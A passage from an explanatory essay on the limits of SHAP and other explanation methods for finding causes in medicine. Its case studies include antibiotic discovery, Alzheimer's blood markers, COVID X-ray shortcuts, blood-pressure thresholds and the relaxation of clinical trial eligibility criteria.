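Later tests can remove a false cause from the list, but they will miss a real cause that ranked too low to be tested, such as smoking in the kidney disease simulation. A real cause can also be listed with the wrong sign. The confounded model in the dose example would lead a team to test a lower dose. A well-run trial would reveal the mistake, but only after participants on the lower dose had got worse. If the trial were too small to detect the harm, the team might conclude that the dose did not matter.

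False leads can also last a long time. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, cites miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad air. Foul smells and stagnant water predicted outbreaks, and sanitation often improved health, so the theory seemed to work. It remained influential even as evidence for germs accumulated. McCormick argues more generally that many incompatible mechanisms can produce the same observations, and that more observations of the same kind need not show which is right.

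A follow-up study can appear to confirm a false hypothesis. Suppose a team sees insulin at the top of a SHAP ranking for kidney disease, then fits a regression to the same records and finds a strong association. If the records omit diabetes, it confounds both analyses. Repeating the analyses on another hospital's records would probably produce the same error, because doctors there also prescribe insulin for diabetes.

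### How much a follow-up study adds

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the follow-up. Suppose that rankings from many studies highlight 1,000 features, and that 100 of these (10%) are causes that someone could modify. Researchers check each feature in an observational study that detects 80% of the causes and wrongly confirms 20% of the other features. The features that pass are

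- 80% of 100 causes = 80
- 20% of 900 other features = 180

Only 80 of the 260 confirmed features, or about 31%, are causes.

The researchers then run a randomised trial for each of the 260. The trials have 80% power, meaning that they detect 80% of real effects, and a false-positive rate of 2.5%. That is the usual 5% threshold, counting only false results in the direction of benefit. The features that pass are now

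- 80% of 80 causes = 64
- 2.5% of 180 other features = 4.5

Of these 68.5 features, about 93% are causes. The same result follows from multiplying the odds at each stage by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate:

(10/90) × (0.80/0.20) × (0.80/0.025) = (1/9) × 4 × 32 ≈ 14.2

Odds of 14.2 to 1 are a probability of about 93%. The observational study multiplies the odds by 4 and the trial by 32, so most of the evidence comes from the trial. The observational study mainly reduces the number of trials, to about 4 for each cause found. If the researchers had sent all 1,000 features straight to trial, they would have found 80 causes, running 12.5 trials for each.

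The saving depends on the assumption that the follow-up wrongly confirms only 20% of the other features. If the follow-up has the same confounding as the original data, it will wrongly confirm many more.

| False-positive rate of the follow-up | Features that pass it | Share that are causes | Share after a successful trial | Trials per cause found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 260 | 31% | 93% | 4 |
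| 50% | 530 | 15% | 85% | 8 |
| 80% | 800 | 10% | 78% | 12.5 |

In the last row, the follow-up confirms false causes as often as real ones, so the share stays at 10%. The researchers run as many trials per discovery as they would without the follow-up, and they lose a fifth of the real causes.

The starting share of 10% is also an assumption, and nobody appears to have measured it for clinical SHAP rankings. If only 1% of the highlighted features were modifiable causes, a follow-up with a 20% false-positive rate would raise the share to about 4%, and a successful trial would then raise it to about 56%. A ranking is worth using to the extent that its starting share exceeds that of other lists, such as one based on plain correlations or clinicians' suggestions. The calculation also leaves out the causes the ranking missed, and it assumes that each trial tests a change in the right direction.

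To lower the follow-up's false-positive rate, researchers need a study that can separate the hypothesis from competing ones. McCormick proposes that anyone who claims to have found a mechanism should do at least one of three things: state the assumptions that would identify it, run tests that could rule out alternatives, or report which alternatives remain. In yeast genetics, for example, the robot scientist Adam began with competing hypotheses, selected experiments that would tell them apart, and revised their probabilities after each result (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*).

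A SHAP ranking contains no rival hypotheses, so researchers have to supply them. One hypothesis about insulin and kidney disease is that insulin damages the kidneys. Another is that diabetes leads to both the insulin prescription and the kidney damage. Comparing patients with equally severe diabetes, some on insulin and some on another treatment, might distinguish the two hypotheses.

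## Explanation-led hypotheses followed to the laboratory

Some hypotheses are much easier to test than one about insulin and kidney disease. If an explanation suggests that a certain chemical structure kills bacteria, a laboratory can add a compound with that structure to a dish of bacteria and see whether they grow. A well-known success of explanation-led research came about this way.

### A new class of antibiotics

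Felix Wong, James Collins and their colleagues searched for new drugs against *Staphylococcus aureus*, including the resistant strains known as MRSA. Wong and Collins summarise the work in Nature's *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023). It had five steps:

1. The team tested 39,312 compounds to see whether they stopped the bacteria from growing, and whether they killed three types of human cell.
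2. They trained graph neural networks on the results. The "graph" here is the molecule itself, with atoms joined by bonds, and has nothing to do with causal graphs.
3. They used the networks to predict the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 compounds. Filtering for high activity, low toxicity, a novel structure and suitable chemistry left 3,646, or about 1 in 3,300.
4. For 380 of these, they computed a "rationale", a part of the molecule that accounts for much of its predicted activity. The search method repeatedly removes atoms and bonds and scores what is left.
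5. They tested compounds from this group in the laboratory and chose one rationale, shared by two compounds, for detailed study.

Both compounds worked against MRSA in the laboratory. One also reduced MRSA in two mouse models, including a difficult-to-treat thigh infection.

The researchers chose which compound each dish of bacteria in the training data received, so an association between a compound and bacterial growth was already close to a causal effect. Most clinical projects lack this advantage because doctors give drugs to patients who already differ in how sick they are. It was less certain which part of the molecule was responsible, because some substructures tend to occur together and the rationale search removes atoms only from the model's input. Tests of whole compounds show that they kill bacteria, but to attribute the effect to the shared substructure, chemists need to compare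 versions of the molecule with and without it.

The rationale also doesn't explain how the compounds work, since the networks had no information about the compounds' targets in the cell. Through further experiments, the team found that the compounds probably disrupt the pH gradient across the bacterial membrane, which bacteria need to produce energy. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong calls the evidence for this mechanism "pretty strong".

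It is hard to say how much of the success is due to the explanations. Collins's laboratory had already discovered another antibiotic candidate, halicin, using a neural network with no explanation step. According to *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, halicin also had little structural similarity to known antibiotics, so a black box can lead to a novel compound without being explained. The rationales helped the team identify a class of related compounds instead of a single one. Wong and Collins report that their approach substantially increased the rate of true discoveries. Lynn Silver, an outside expert quoted in the same summary, thought it "may well improve the odds" compared with random screening, but a good predictive model should do that even without explanations.

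These results are still far from a treatment. Wong and Collins say that the compounds' clinical potential depends partly on whether they work in the presence of blood proteins. According to Yale Scientific, the project took two years, much of it spent developing the method.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, known as cell-free DNA, into the blood. Prima Mente built Pleiades, a model that takes these fragments as input along with their methylation, chemical tags that help regulate genes. The company then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis.

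In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire, a company that develops explanation methods, examined the model. Its researchers expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to the disease. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler components, and measured how much each component influenced the diagnosis. Nine components accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

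To test this lead, the researchers built a simple logistic regression that used only fragment lengths. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features, and kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 of 100 resampled versions of the training data. They then repeated the procedure with the kinds of marker proposed in earlier research, and tested each model on 25 people from another cohort.

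| Inputs | AUROC in 25 new people (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 (0.56 to 0.95) |
| Methylation | 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79) |
| Estimated cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 (0.31 to 0.78) |
| All three | 0.84 (0.66 to 0.97) |

Few projects compare a lead from an explanation with leads from the literature, so this test is valuable. Fragment length did best of the three, but its advantage is uncertain because the intervals are wide and overlap substantially.

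So far, the follow-up has replicated an association. Nobody changed the length of anyone's DNA fragments, and there would be little reason to try, because fragment length reflects how DNA is packed in cells and how it breaks down. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* reports that most fragments in blood are about 167 base pairs long, roughly the length of DNA that wraps around one cluster of packing proteins and links it to the next. Fragments from tumours tend to be shorter. Dying brain or immune cells might change the pattern in Alzheimer's disease too, in which case fragment length would be a marker of the disease.

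A blood test needs only a marker, as long as the marker depends on the disease and not on how a clinic handled the samples. *Computational Methods and Challenges in Cell-Free DNA Analysis for Multi-Cancer Early Detection* (2026) calls for standard protocols before doctors rely on such measures. Goodfire's researchers tried to reduce the effect of sample handling by ranking the measurements within each person, but they acknowledge that a confounder could explain why fragment length is predictive. Testing a second cohort is a good safeguard unless its patient and control samples differ in the same artificial way.

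The classifier did not work for Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier may be specific to Alzheimer's, but it may instead transfer poorly to data collected elsewhere.

Goodfire's page for potential customers, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, goes further and suggests that the results, if validated, could help identify targets for new treatments. Identifying such targets would require evidence that something related to fragment length causes the disease. The research post says further work is needed to establish whether the genes near the informative regions have any causal role. Experiments to validate the markers were under way when Goodfire published the customer page.

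It can take researchers a long time to settle whether a marker of a disease is also a cause. *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery* (Ng, Masarone and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation that is higher in people with cardiovascular disease. Researchers long disagreed about whether the disease raises the protein or the protein contributes to the disease. Studies that followed people over time found that the protein rises before heart attacks and similar events, which makes it a useful predictor. But obesity could come before both, so the timing does not show that lowering the protein would prevent heart attacks.

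### Sex in retinal photographs

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could predict a person's sex from a retinal photograph, with an AUROC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists knew of no clear difference between men's and women's retinas. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result.

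Later work did find a signal. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports an AUROC of 0.93 for a model trained on 84,743 photographs. On 252 photographs from a different source, an eye hospital, the model was right 78.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes but only 69.4% for eyes with disease of the fovea, the small area responsible for sharp central vision. This suggests that the model uses the fovea. Comparing diseased and healthy eyes is a little like an experiment on the fovea, but the diseased eyes may also have differed in other ways, such as photograph quality.

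A second model seems to have relied on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye (*Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*). Both findings could be correct, since different models can use different signals in the same images.

Causation is not in doubt here, because no change to the retina would change a person's sex, but it is still unclear what the difference consists of. Explanations of similar models are harder to interpret when the outcome is a disease. Models that predict cardiovascular risk factors from retinal photographs focus on the blood vessels and the optic disc, but *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment from Retinal Fundus Images Using a CSP-ConvNext Model* says that researchers have yet to establish a causal relationship between such features and cardiovascular outcomes. Matching the groups being compared can rule out some alternative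 explanations. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, looked for differences in how diabetes damages men's and women's eyes. They selected 2,967 images so that the two groups were similar in age, ethnicity and severity of disease.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Explanations can also reveal that a model has learned something useless. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied explanation methods to such networks and found that the networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. These were the networks in Oh and Jin's first case. According to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform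 Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, the shortcuts included other text on the image and the image's borders, besides the left and right markers.

This use of an explanation is easier to justify than using one to search for causes of disease. "The network relies on the marker" is a claim about the network, and researchers can test it by covering the marker and running the network again. The test costs almost nothing and involves no patients. Someone still has to recognise that a highlighted feature is irrelevant, which is easy when the feature is a letter in the corner of an image.

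DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a network on data from other hospitals is not a sufficient check, because a shortcut may work there too.

Some features are difficult to classify. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found that heatmaps highlighted relevant areas of the lungs, but also breathing tubes, heart monitor wires and annotations. A breathing tube is a real clue to severe disease, because doctors insert one when a patient is gravely ill. But the tube doesn't cause the disease, and a model that depends on it would be of little use for early detection.

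### Reports of side effects

Artefacts were easier to recognise in a study of antibiotics because each feature had a name. Dai, Li and Xiao (2026), in *Antibiotic-associated adverse events in bone and joint infections*, used the American database to which doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects. From about 20 million reports, they selected 9,072 that involved bone or joint infections and any of 17 antibiotics. They trained a boosted tree model to predict which reports described a death or a life-threatening event. The model had an AUROC of 0.82.

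The model used 38 features, which Dai and colleagues had sorted into three groups in advance. Five were biological, such as age and weight, 25 concerned the drugs and treatment, and eight described the report itself. SHAP ranked age first and the year of the report second. Five of the top 20 features described the reporting process:

- the year of the report
- the number of reactions it listed
- whether it came from the United States
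- whether a physician submitted it
- whether it named one of the antibiotics as the main suspect.

A random selection of 20 of the 38 features would have included about four from this group, so the SHAP ranking did nothing to filter out such features. Dai and colleagues warn against interpreting these features causally, and sorting the features in advance made the problem easy to see.

Treatment length, which ranked third, is more ambiguous. Dai and colleagues suggest that it may partly reflect how thorough a report is. Death also ends treatment, so a short course may sometimes result from the outcome. Readers could therefore be wrong to infer from the label "treatment" that it is a cause.

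The same paper contains a more dangerous example, drawn from ordinary report counts rather than SHAP. In the full database, the odds of a report mentioning *Clostridioides difficile*, a serious bowel infection, were almost 23 times as high if it also mentioned the antibiotic vancomycin (reporting odds ratio 22.78). But doctors use vancomycin to treat this infection. Of the 2,215 reports that mentioned both, 34% explicitly gave the infection as the reason for the drug, and only 18.5% named vancomycin as the main suspect.

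Among the reports on bone and joint infections, the ratio fell to 1.29, and to 0.89 when Dai and colleagues counted only drugs listed as main suspects. Part of this drop may have occurred because the comparison group had also taken antibiotics, many of which can lead to the same bowel infection.

Such a check can also remove a real effect. Levofloxacin and related antibiotics are known to damage tendons, and the full database showed a strong signal for this (a ratio of 29.1 for levofloxacin). The signal disappeared within the bone and joint cohort. Dai and colleagues suggest that doctors may have attributed tendon problems in these patients to surgery, immobility or the infection. Overall, 28 of the 103 strongest signals remained after the comparison within the cohort. Some of the other 75, though not the tendon signal, were probably artefacts.

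### How the tests compare

| Highlighted factor | Manipulation | Cost of a first test | How a wrong lead could harm patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an antibiotic molecule | Researchers gave whole compounds to bacteria and mice | Low in bacteria, higher in mice | Only if it also got through safety tests and clinical trials |
| DNA fragment length | None | Low with stored data, higher with new patients | Misdiagnosis, if clinics adopted the blood test |
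| Area of the retina | None, though disease had altered the area in some eyes | Low with existing photographs | Little risk when predicting sex |
| Marker on an X-ray | Researchers can edit the image and rerun the model | Almost none | Missed infections, if hospitals used the model |
| Feature of a side-effect report | None | Low with existing reports | Little risk from report year, but serious risk from a misread drug |

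Only the antibiotic project tested a highlighted factor by giving something to living organisms. It also had several safeguards to stop a wrong lead from reaching a patient. A compound that does not kill bacteria fails in laboratory dish tests, and one that harms mice is unlikely to go further.

The vancomycin example has no such safeguards. Hospitals already stock the drug, so a doctor who misread the association could withhold an effective treatment the same day. Most clinical SHAP rankings resemble this example more than the antibiotic project, because their data come from ordinary care, their features include treatments that doctors can change at once, and often no cheap experiment would expose a mistake. The success with antibiotics is therefore weak evidence that a ranking from hospital records will lead to an effective treatment.

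### The missing failures

A successful case proves that explanations can lead to a discovery, but nobody can calculate how often they do without also counting the leads that failed. Teams have more reason to publish a new antibiotic than a list of highlighted features that led to no discovery, and a company that sells explanation software has little reason to advertise its failures.

Selective publication can also make a worthless lead look good, especially when studies are small. Suppose researchers test a useless marker on 25 people, about half of whom have the disease. Chance alone will give it an AUROC of 0.78 or higher about once in 100 tries. A single result like Goodfire's is therefore unlikely to be pure chance. But if 100 teams tested useless markers and only the best result were published, readers would probably see an AUROC of about 0.8. The mouse results for the antibiotic are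 less vulnerable to selective publication because they rest on repeated experiments of different kinds.

Ng and colleagues warn that false discoveries are likely when researchers search many biological measurements in a small group of patients. They see explanations as a way to examine a prediction before paying for a validation study. That could save money if explanations help researchers pick out true findings more often than simpler methods do, but few studies compare the two.

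*Decoding the genomic symphony* (Bracher-Smith and Escott-Price, 2025) reports that machine learning on genetic data has so far predicted brain disorders about as well as polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. One large study of Alzheimer's disease used machine learning to find apparently new genetic regions, but predicted the disease no better than a polygenic risk score. Across studies, AUROCs for Alzheimer's ranged from 0.49 to 0.97. Some results in the field exceed what the heritability of the disease should allow, which suggests errors such as information from the test data leaking into training. According to the review, researchers also often omit or fail to report important validation steps, and sometimes overstate their conclusions.

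A fair comparison of ways to choose hypotheses would use three lists for the same disease: the top SHAP features, the features with the strongest plain correlations, and the features clinicians suggest. Researchers would test every feature in the same way, without knowing which list it came from, and publish all the results. No published study appears to have done this with a clinical SHAP ranking. Goodfire's comparison with published markers comes closest among these cases, but it involved one disease, 25 test subjects and no intervention. Flaxman and colleagues made a much larger comparison and found that SHAP had no advantage over plain correlation, but they used simulated systems.

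## How explanations enter the design of causal studies

When designing a study to estimate a causal effect, some researchers also use explanations to choose an exposure and its dose, the variables to adjust for, the patients eligible for a trial, and the subgroups to examine.

### Exposure and dose

A ranking of predictors can lead researchers to study the wrong exposure. *Causality and exposome* (Vineis, 2025) discusses an example in which machine learning ranks obesity first among the predictors of cardiovascular disease, ahead of ultra-processed food and socioeconomic status. But obesity may lie on the causal path from ultra-processed food to cardiovascular disease, and socioeconomic status affects both diet and weight. The ranking is therefore no reason to test a weight-loss programme instead of a change in diet.

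Researchers also read doses and targets from a SHAP dependence plot, which shows each patient's SHAP value for a feature against the feature's value. They often look for the point where the curve crosses zero. *Early risk stratification of sepsis-related liver injury via machine learning* interprets these points as potential risk thresholds, beyond which a predictor has a different or stronger effect. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, a study of patients who had surgery for a fragility fracture, reports thresholds of about 11 g/dL for haemoglobin and 135 mEq/L for sodium.

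Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal mean arterial pressure for favorable neurological outcomes*, used this method to look for the best blood pressure after a cardiac arrest. They trained a random forest on data from 291 patients at one Korean hospital to predict who would leave hospital with good brain function (AUROC 0.93). Its 46 features included blood pressure in each of the first 24 hours. The SHAP curves crossed zero at a median of 79.56 mmHg, and they suggest that keeping pressure at or above 80 mmHg may help recovery, whereas the guidelines they cite recommend at least 65 mmHg.

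A zero crossing need not be a threshold. In a linear model, the curve crosses zero at the cohort's average, although the risk changes no faster there than anywhere else. If the curve flattens at high values, the crossing falls somewhat below the average. The median pressure in this cohort was between 82 and 85 mmHg at the four times the paper reports, so the curve would probably cross zero near 80 even if 80 had no special importance. Lee and colleagues note that the threshold stayed much the same throughout the 24 hours, but the median pressure was also stable.

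Confounding is also a problem, because a badly damaged heart can cause both low pressure and a poor outcome. Patients who recovered well had needed far less medication to support their circulation than those who did not (a median total score of 96 compared with 338) and had spent less time in resuscitation (6 minutes compared with 23). The model includes these measures, but they may not capture all the differences in severity. The model also includes pressures and drug doses from later hours, which early pressure affects, so some of its inputs are mediators.

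Randomised trials had already tested higher blood-pressure targets. *Blood-Pressure Targets in Comatose Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* (2022) compared targets of 63 and 77 mmHg, in 789 patients according to the American College of Cardiology's *The BOX Trial* (2023). Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this trial and two others found no benefit from the higher target. They object that treatment in the trials began two to three hours after the heart restarted, that most participants had a heart rhythm with a better prognosis, and that the pressures achieved differed by only about 11 mmHg. The trials may therefore have missed a benefit in the first hours or in other patients. But the SHAP plots also gave a threshold of about 80 mmHg for hours 7 to 24, when treatment in the trials had already begun, so the late start does not explain the disagreement over those hours.

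Observational studies disagree about the target too. Lee and colleagues cite a registry study in which deaths were least common at about 60 to 63 mmHg. They consider it consistent with their own result because both studies found that very low and very high pressures were worse, but 60 and 80 mmHg are quite different targets for a doctor to set.

Treatment can also make a risk curve misleading. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* analyses intensive care records in which patients with a blood sodium above 155 mEq/L died less often than those at 145, the top of the healthy range. Doctors gave more water and electrolyte replacement once sodium reached about 150. Similarly, pneumonia patients with a very high creatinine level, a sign of kidney failure, had better survival. The paper warns that an automated protocol might target high creatinine and withhold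 treatment to maintain it. A human reader would probably notice that mistake, but could more easily miss one involving a blood pressure of 80, which looks reasonable.

A SHAP dependence plot may not even show how the model's own prediction changes with a feature. Günther and colleagues explain that a plot for age shows only the SHAP values of age. If age interacts with other features, changing a patient's age also changes the SHAP values of those features, so the prediction may move in a way the plot does not show.

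To study a dose properly, researchers first have to define an action, such as giving noradrenaline within an hour to keep blood pressure above 80, because fluids and noradrenaline might have different effects even if they produced the same pressure. They can then randomise patients to different targets, or compare similar patients whose doctors followed different strategies. A SHAP plot might suggest a range of doses to include. *Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients*, a study of sepsis with kidney injury, is more cautious about its plots, and states that the turning points are not thresholds for intervention or therapeutic targets.

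### Adjustment variables

An observational study of a treatment has to adjust for confounders, and some researchers choose them by how well they predict the outcome. *Assessing the impact of phosphodiesterase 5 inhibitors on survival in men* examined whether a class of erectile dysfunction drugs affects survival after rectal cancer. The study made treated and untreated men comparable by matching them on seven variables, chosen mainly because they were the strongest predictors of survival in a regression and a random forest. *Association between early platelet aggregation function and 30-day mortality*, a study of patients with bleeding in the brain, used three selection methods and clinical judgement to choose five variables.

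Predictive importance is a poor guide because a confounder has to be related to both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose that previous stroke raises a disability score by 4 points and living alone raises it by 1 point. Among treated patients, 30% have had a stroke and 70% live alone. Among untreated patients, the figures are 25% and 10%. If the effects simply add up, the bias in a raw comparison of the two groups is

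4 × (0.30 − 0.25) + 1 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

Stroke predicts disability much better than living alone does, but living alone causes three quarters of the bias, so a team that adjusted only for stroke, the top-ranked variable, would leave most of the confounding in place. In the rectal cancer study, having a partner might strongly affect whether a man asks for the drug but only modestly affect his survival.

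Importance can also favour variables that a study should leave out. Suppose that each unit of X raises M by 0.5, and each unit of M raises Y by 2:

M = 0.5X + noise

Y = 2M + noise

The effect of X on Y is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If nothing else affects both X and Y, regressing Y on X alone gives the correct slope of 1. Once M is added to the regression, the best prediction is 2M and the slope for X is 0. Adjusting for M, a mediator, removes the effect the study was meant to measure, yet M would come first in any ranking of predictors.

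This could happen in the platelet study. One of its five variables is the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. If poor platelet function leads to a larger bleed, which makes patients less conscious and more likely to die, adjusting for consciousness would hide part of the harm.

Including a collider as a predictor can make a variable appear to have an effect when it has none. Let X and Y be independent, each with variance 1, and let C = X + Y + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. For example, C might be readmission to hospital, with a drug's side effects and the severity of the disease both making it more likely. The best prediction of Y from X and C is ½(C − X), so the slope for X is −0.5 although its true effect is 0.

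An instrument is a variable that affects the treatment but is related to the outcome only through the treatment. In the earlier dose example, the dose was X = U + noise, where U was unmeasured severity, and the outcome was Y = −X + 3U. Suppose now that the noise comes from the doctors' habits, because some prescribe more than others, and that the records include this variable, Z. Then U = X − Z, and

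Y = −X + 3(X − Z) = 2X − 3Z

Adjusting for Z raises the slope for the dose from +0.5 to +2, although the true effect is −1. The adjustment removes the harmless variation in dose and leaves only the part that depends on severity, so the bias doubles from 1.5 to 3.

| Extra variable | True effect of X | Estimate without adjustment | Estimate after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 1 | 1 | 0 |
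| Collider | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Instrument, with severity unmeasured | −1 | +0.5 | +2 |

In all three examples, the extra variable has a larger average absolute SHAP value than X, so a team that selected covariates by importance would include it. Yet Z is very useful for a different analysis, because each unit of Z raises the dose by 1 and lowers the symptom score by 1. Dividing the change in symptom score by the change in dose gives −1, the true effect of the drug.

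Statisticians have developed ways to keep instruments out of an adjustment. *Modeling Versus Balancing Approaches to Addressing Instrumental Variables in Weighting* compares three of them. One, the outcome-adaptive lasso, models who gets the treatment and penalises variables more heavily if they are weakly related to the outcome. Another, stable confounder selection, orders the variables by their associations with the treatment and the outcome, then adds them one at a time to find the smallest set at which the estimated effect stops changing much. These methods can trim a list that already contains every confounder. In the dose example, severity is missing and Z has a weight of −3 in the outcome model, so the outcome-adaptive lasso would probably keep Z.

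A sound choice of adjustment variables starts with a causal graph and the back-door criterion, which rules out any variable the treatment could have changed. Predictive importance is useful after that, because adjusting for a strong predictor of the outcome that the treatment cannot affect usually makes the estimate more precise, even in a randomised trial.

### Scoring the confounding itself

*ConfoundingSHAP* replaces predictive importance with a score for confounding. For each set S of covariates, it compares two quantities:

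- the difference in outcome between treated and untreated patients who have the same values of the covariates in S
- the average treatment effect for those patients after adjustment for all the covariates.

The gap between the two is the bias that remains when a study adjusts only for S. The payoff in the Shapley formula is the negative of the average gap, so each covariate's score is the average bias that adjusting for it removes. The scores add up to the total bias of the unadjusted comparison. In the disability example, if stroke and living alone are unrelated within each treatment group, stroke scores 0.2 and living alone scores 0.6, which is the right order for this purpose.

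In ten simulations with 17 covariates, the method ranked the five true confounders as the top five. The researchers also applied it to a well-known study of right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to monitor seriously ill patients. An illness severity score was among the main confounders, which makes clinical sense. As a check, the researchers added the patient's ID number, and it scored close to zero. These results are encouraging, but nobody knows the true amount of confounding in the real data.

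The method assumes that the full set of covariates is a correct adjustment set. The covariates must all precede the treatment, there must be no unmeasured confounding, and every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving either treatment. If someone includes a mediator, the method will treat it as a confounder. In the earlier mediator example, if X is a treatment that patients either get or do not get, the raw difference is 1 and the fully adjusted effect is 0, so M receives a confounding score of 1 even though there is no confounding.

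A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a covariate may increase the bias in some sets and reduce it in others. Dropping every covariate with a score near zero could therefore reintroduce bias. The method is most useful after a team has justified its covariates on other grounds. The team can then use it, for example, to decide which covariates a new study must measure carefully.

### Eligibility criteria

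Clinical trials exclude many patients, often because of laboratory results such as platelet counts. In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021) asked what would happen if trials excluded fewer. Their system, Trial Pathfinder, imitated completed trials using the health records of 61,094 patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer.

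For a given set S of criteria, the system selects the patients who meet them and compares those who received the trial's treatment with those who received the alternative. This gives a hazard ratio, HR(S), which is the death rate at any given time in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment. The system repeats this for different sets of criteria and applies the Shapley formula, with HR(S) as the payoff. A criterion's Shapley value is the average change in the hazard ratio from adding that criterion to a set of others. A negative value means that the criterion tends to select patients for whom the treatment looks more effective, while a value of zero or above makes the criterion a candidate for removal.

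Many common criteria, including several laboratory limits, hardly affected the hazard ratio. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, only 30% of the patients who had received the treatments met the original criteria. When Liu and colleagues used their data to relax the criteria, the number of eligible patients more than doubled on average, and the hazard ratio for survival fell by an average of 0.05. They concluded that many excluded patients could benefit from the treatments. Analyses of other cancers and of safety data from trials supported this. In an account by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Ruishan Liu describes trial criteria as restrictive, "overly so in many cases."

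The payoff in this analysis is an estimate of a treatment effect, whereas a clinical SHAP ranking explains a predictive model. The estimate's causal content comes from the emulated trial, and the Shapley formula only divides up differences between such estimates. The features are also decisions that researchers can change, since a trial's designers can drop a platelet-count limit without altering any patient's platelets.

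*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* objects to a claim it quotes from Liu and colleagues, that criteria with Shapley values near zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival". An invented example with two criteria shows why a Shapley value near zero does not imply that a criterion has no effect.

| Criteria in force | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Only the first | 0.70 |
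| Only the second | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.80 |

The Shapley value of the first criterion is

½(0.70 − 0.80) + ½(0.80 − 0.70) = 0

and the same is true of the second. Yet dropping either one from a trial that uses both would change the hazard ratio from 0.80 to 0.70. The average is zero because the criterion lowers the ratio in one context and raises it in the other. The paper's formal theorem assumes features that can take more than a few values, so it does not strictly cover criteria that are either on or off, but the example needs no theorem.

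The paper's remedy is to rerun the calculation with the change of interest. A trial with 18 criteria has 262,144 possible sets of criteria, but testing the effect of dropping each criterion on its own takes only 18 more runs. The objection applies less to Liu and colleagues' main result than to their comments on single criteria, because the main result compares the hazard ratio under the original criteria with the ratio under the relaxed ones.

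It matters more whether the emulated trials give the right answer. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* tested a revised version of the method on nine trials in patients whose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, had come back or resisted treatment. It used data on 6,915 patients from Flatiron Health and 13,982 from Optum, two American databases. The outcome was the time until the disease progressed or the patient died. The researchers weighted the patients to make the treatment groups comparable, and repeated each analysis on 1,000 resampled datasets to measure its uncertainty.

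The emulated hazard ratios often differed greatly from those of the real trials. These are the results in the Flatiron data under the original criteria, as far as the records allowed the researchers to apply them:

| Trial | Hazard ratio in the real trial | Hazard ratio in the emulation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CASTOR | 0.39 | 1.08 (0.69 to 1.71) |
| ENDEAVOR | 0.79 | 1.19 (0.84 to 1.69) |
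| ELOQUENT-2 | 0.70 | 1.59 (0.96 to 2.66) |
| POLLUX | 0.37 | 0.68 (0.46 to 1.01) |
| NIMBUS | 0.48 | 1.22 (0.63 to 2.37) |
| TOURMALINE | 0.74 | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.67) |
| CANDOR | 0.63 | 0.94 (0.37 to 2.38) |
| ASPIRE | 0.69 | 0.60 (0.26 to 1.39) |
| APOLLO | 0.63 | 0.64 (0.39 to 1.05) |

All nine real trials favoured the new treatment, but in five of the emulations the estimate was above 1. The records were incomplete, so for CASTOR, for example, the researchers could apply only 18 of the 34 criteria. About 40% of the Flatiron patients had no recorded score for general fitness, and the analysis counted them as eligible. The method kept or dropped criteria according to whether their Shapley values were below −0.01, but a difference of 0.01 between sets of criteria means little when the emulation's estimate differs from the trial's result by 0.3 or more.

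The two databases also supported different decisions. In the Flatiron data, the fitness criterion seemed worth keeping in eight of the nine trials, but Optum did not record patients' fitness. The Optum data supported relaxing the exclusions for HIV, heart problems and lung disease, while the Flatiron data on these were inconclusive. The gain in patients was much smaller than in lung cancer. With the relaxed criteria, the Flatiron cohorts grew by an average of 47 patients, or about 20%, and the hazard ratio fell by 0.12. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because the researchers chose the criteria and measured the improvement in the same patients.

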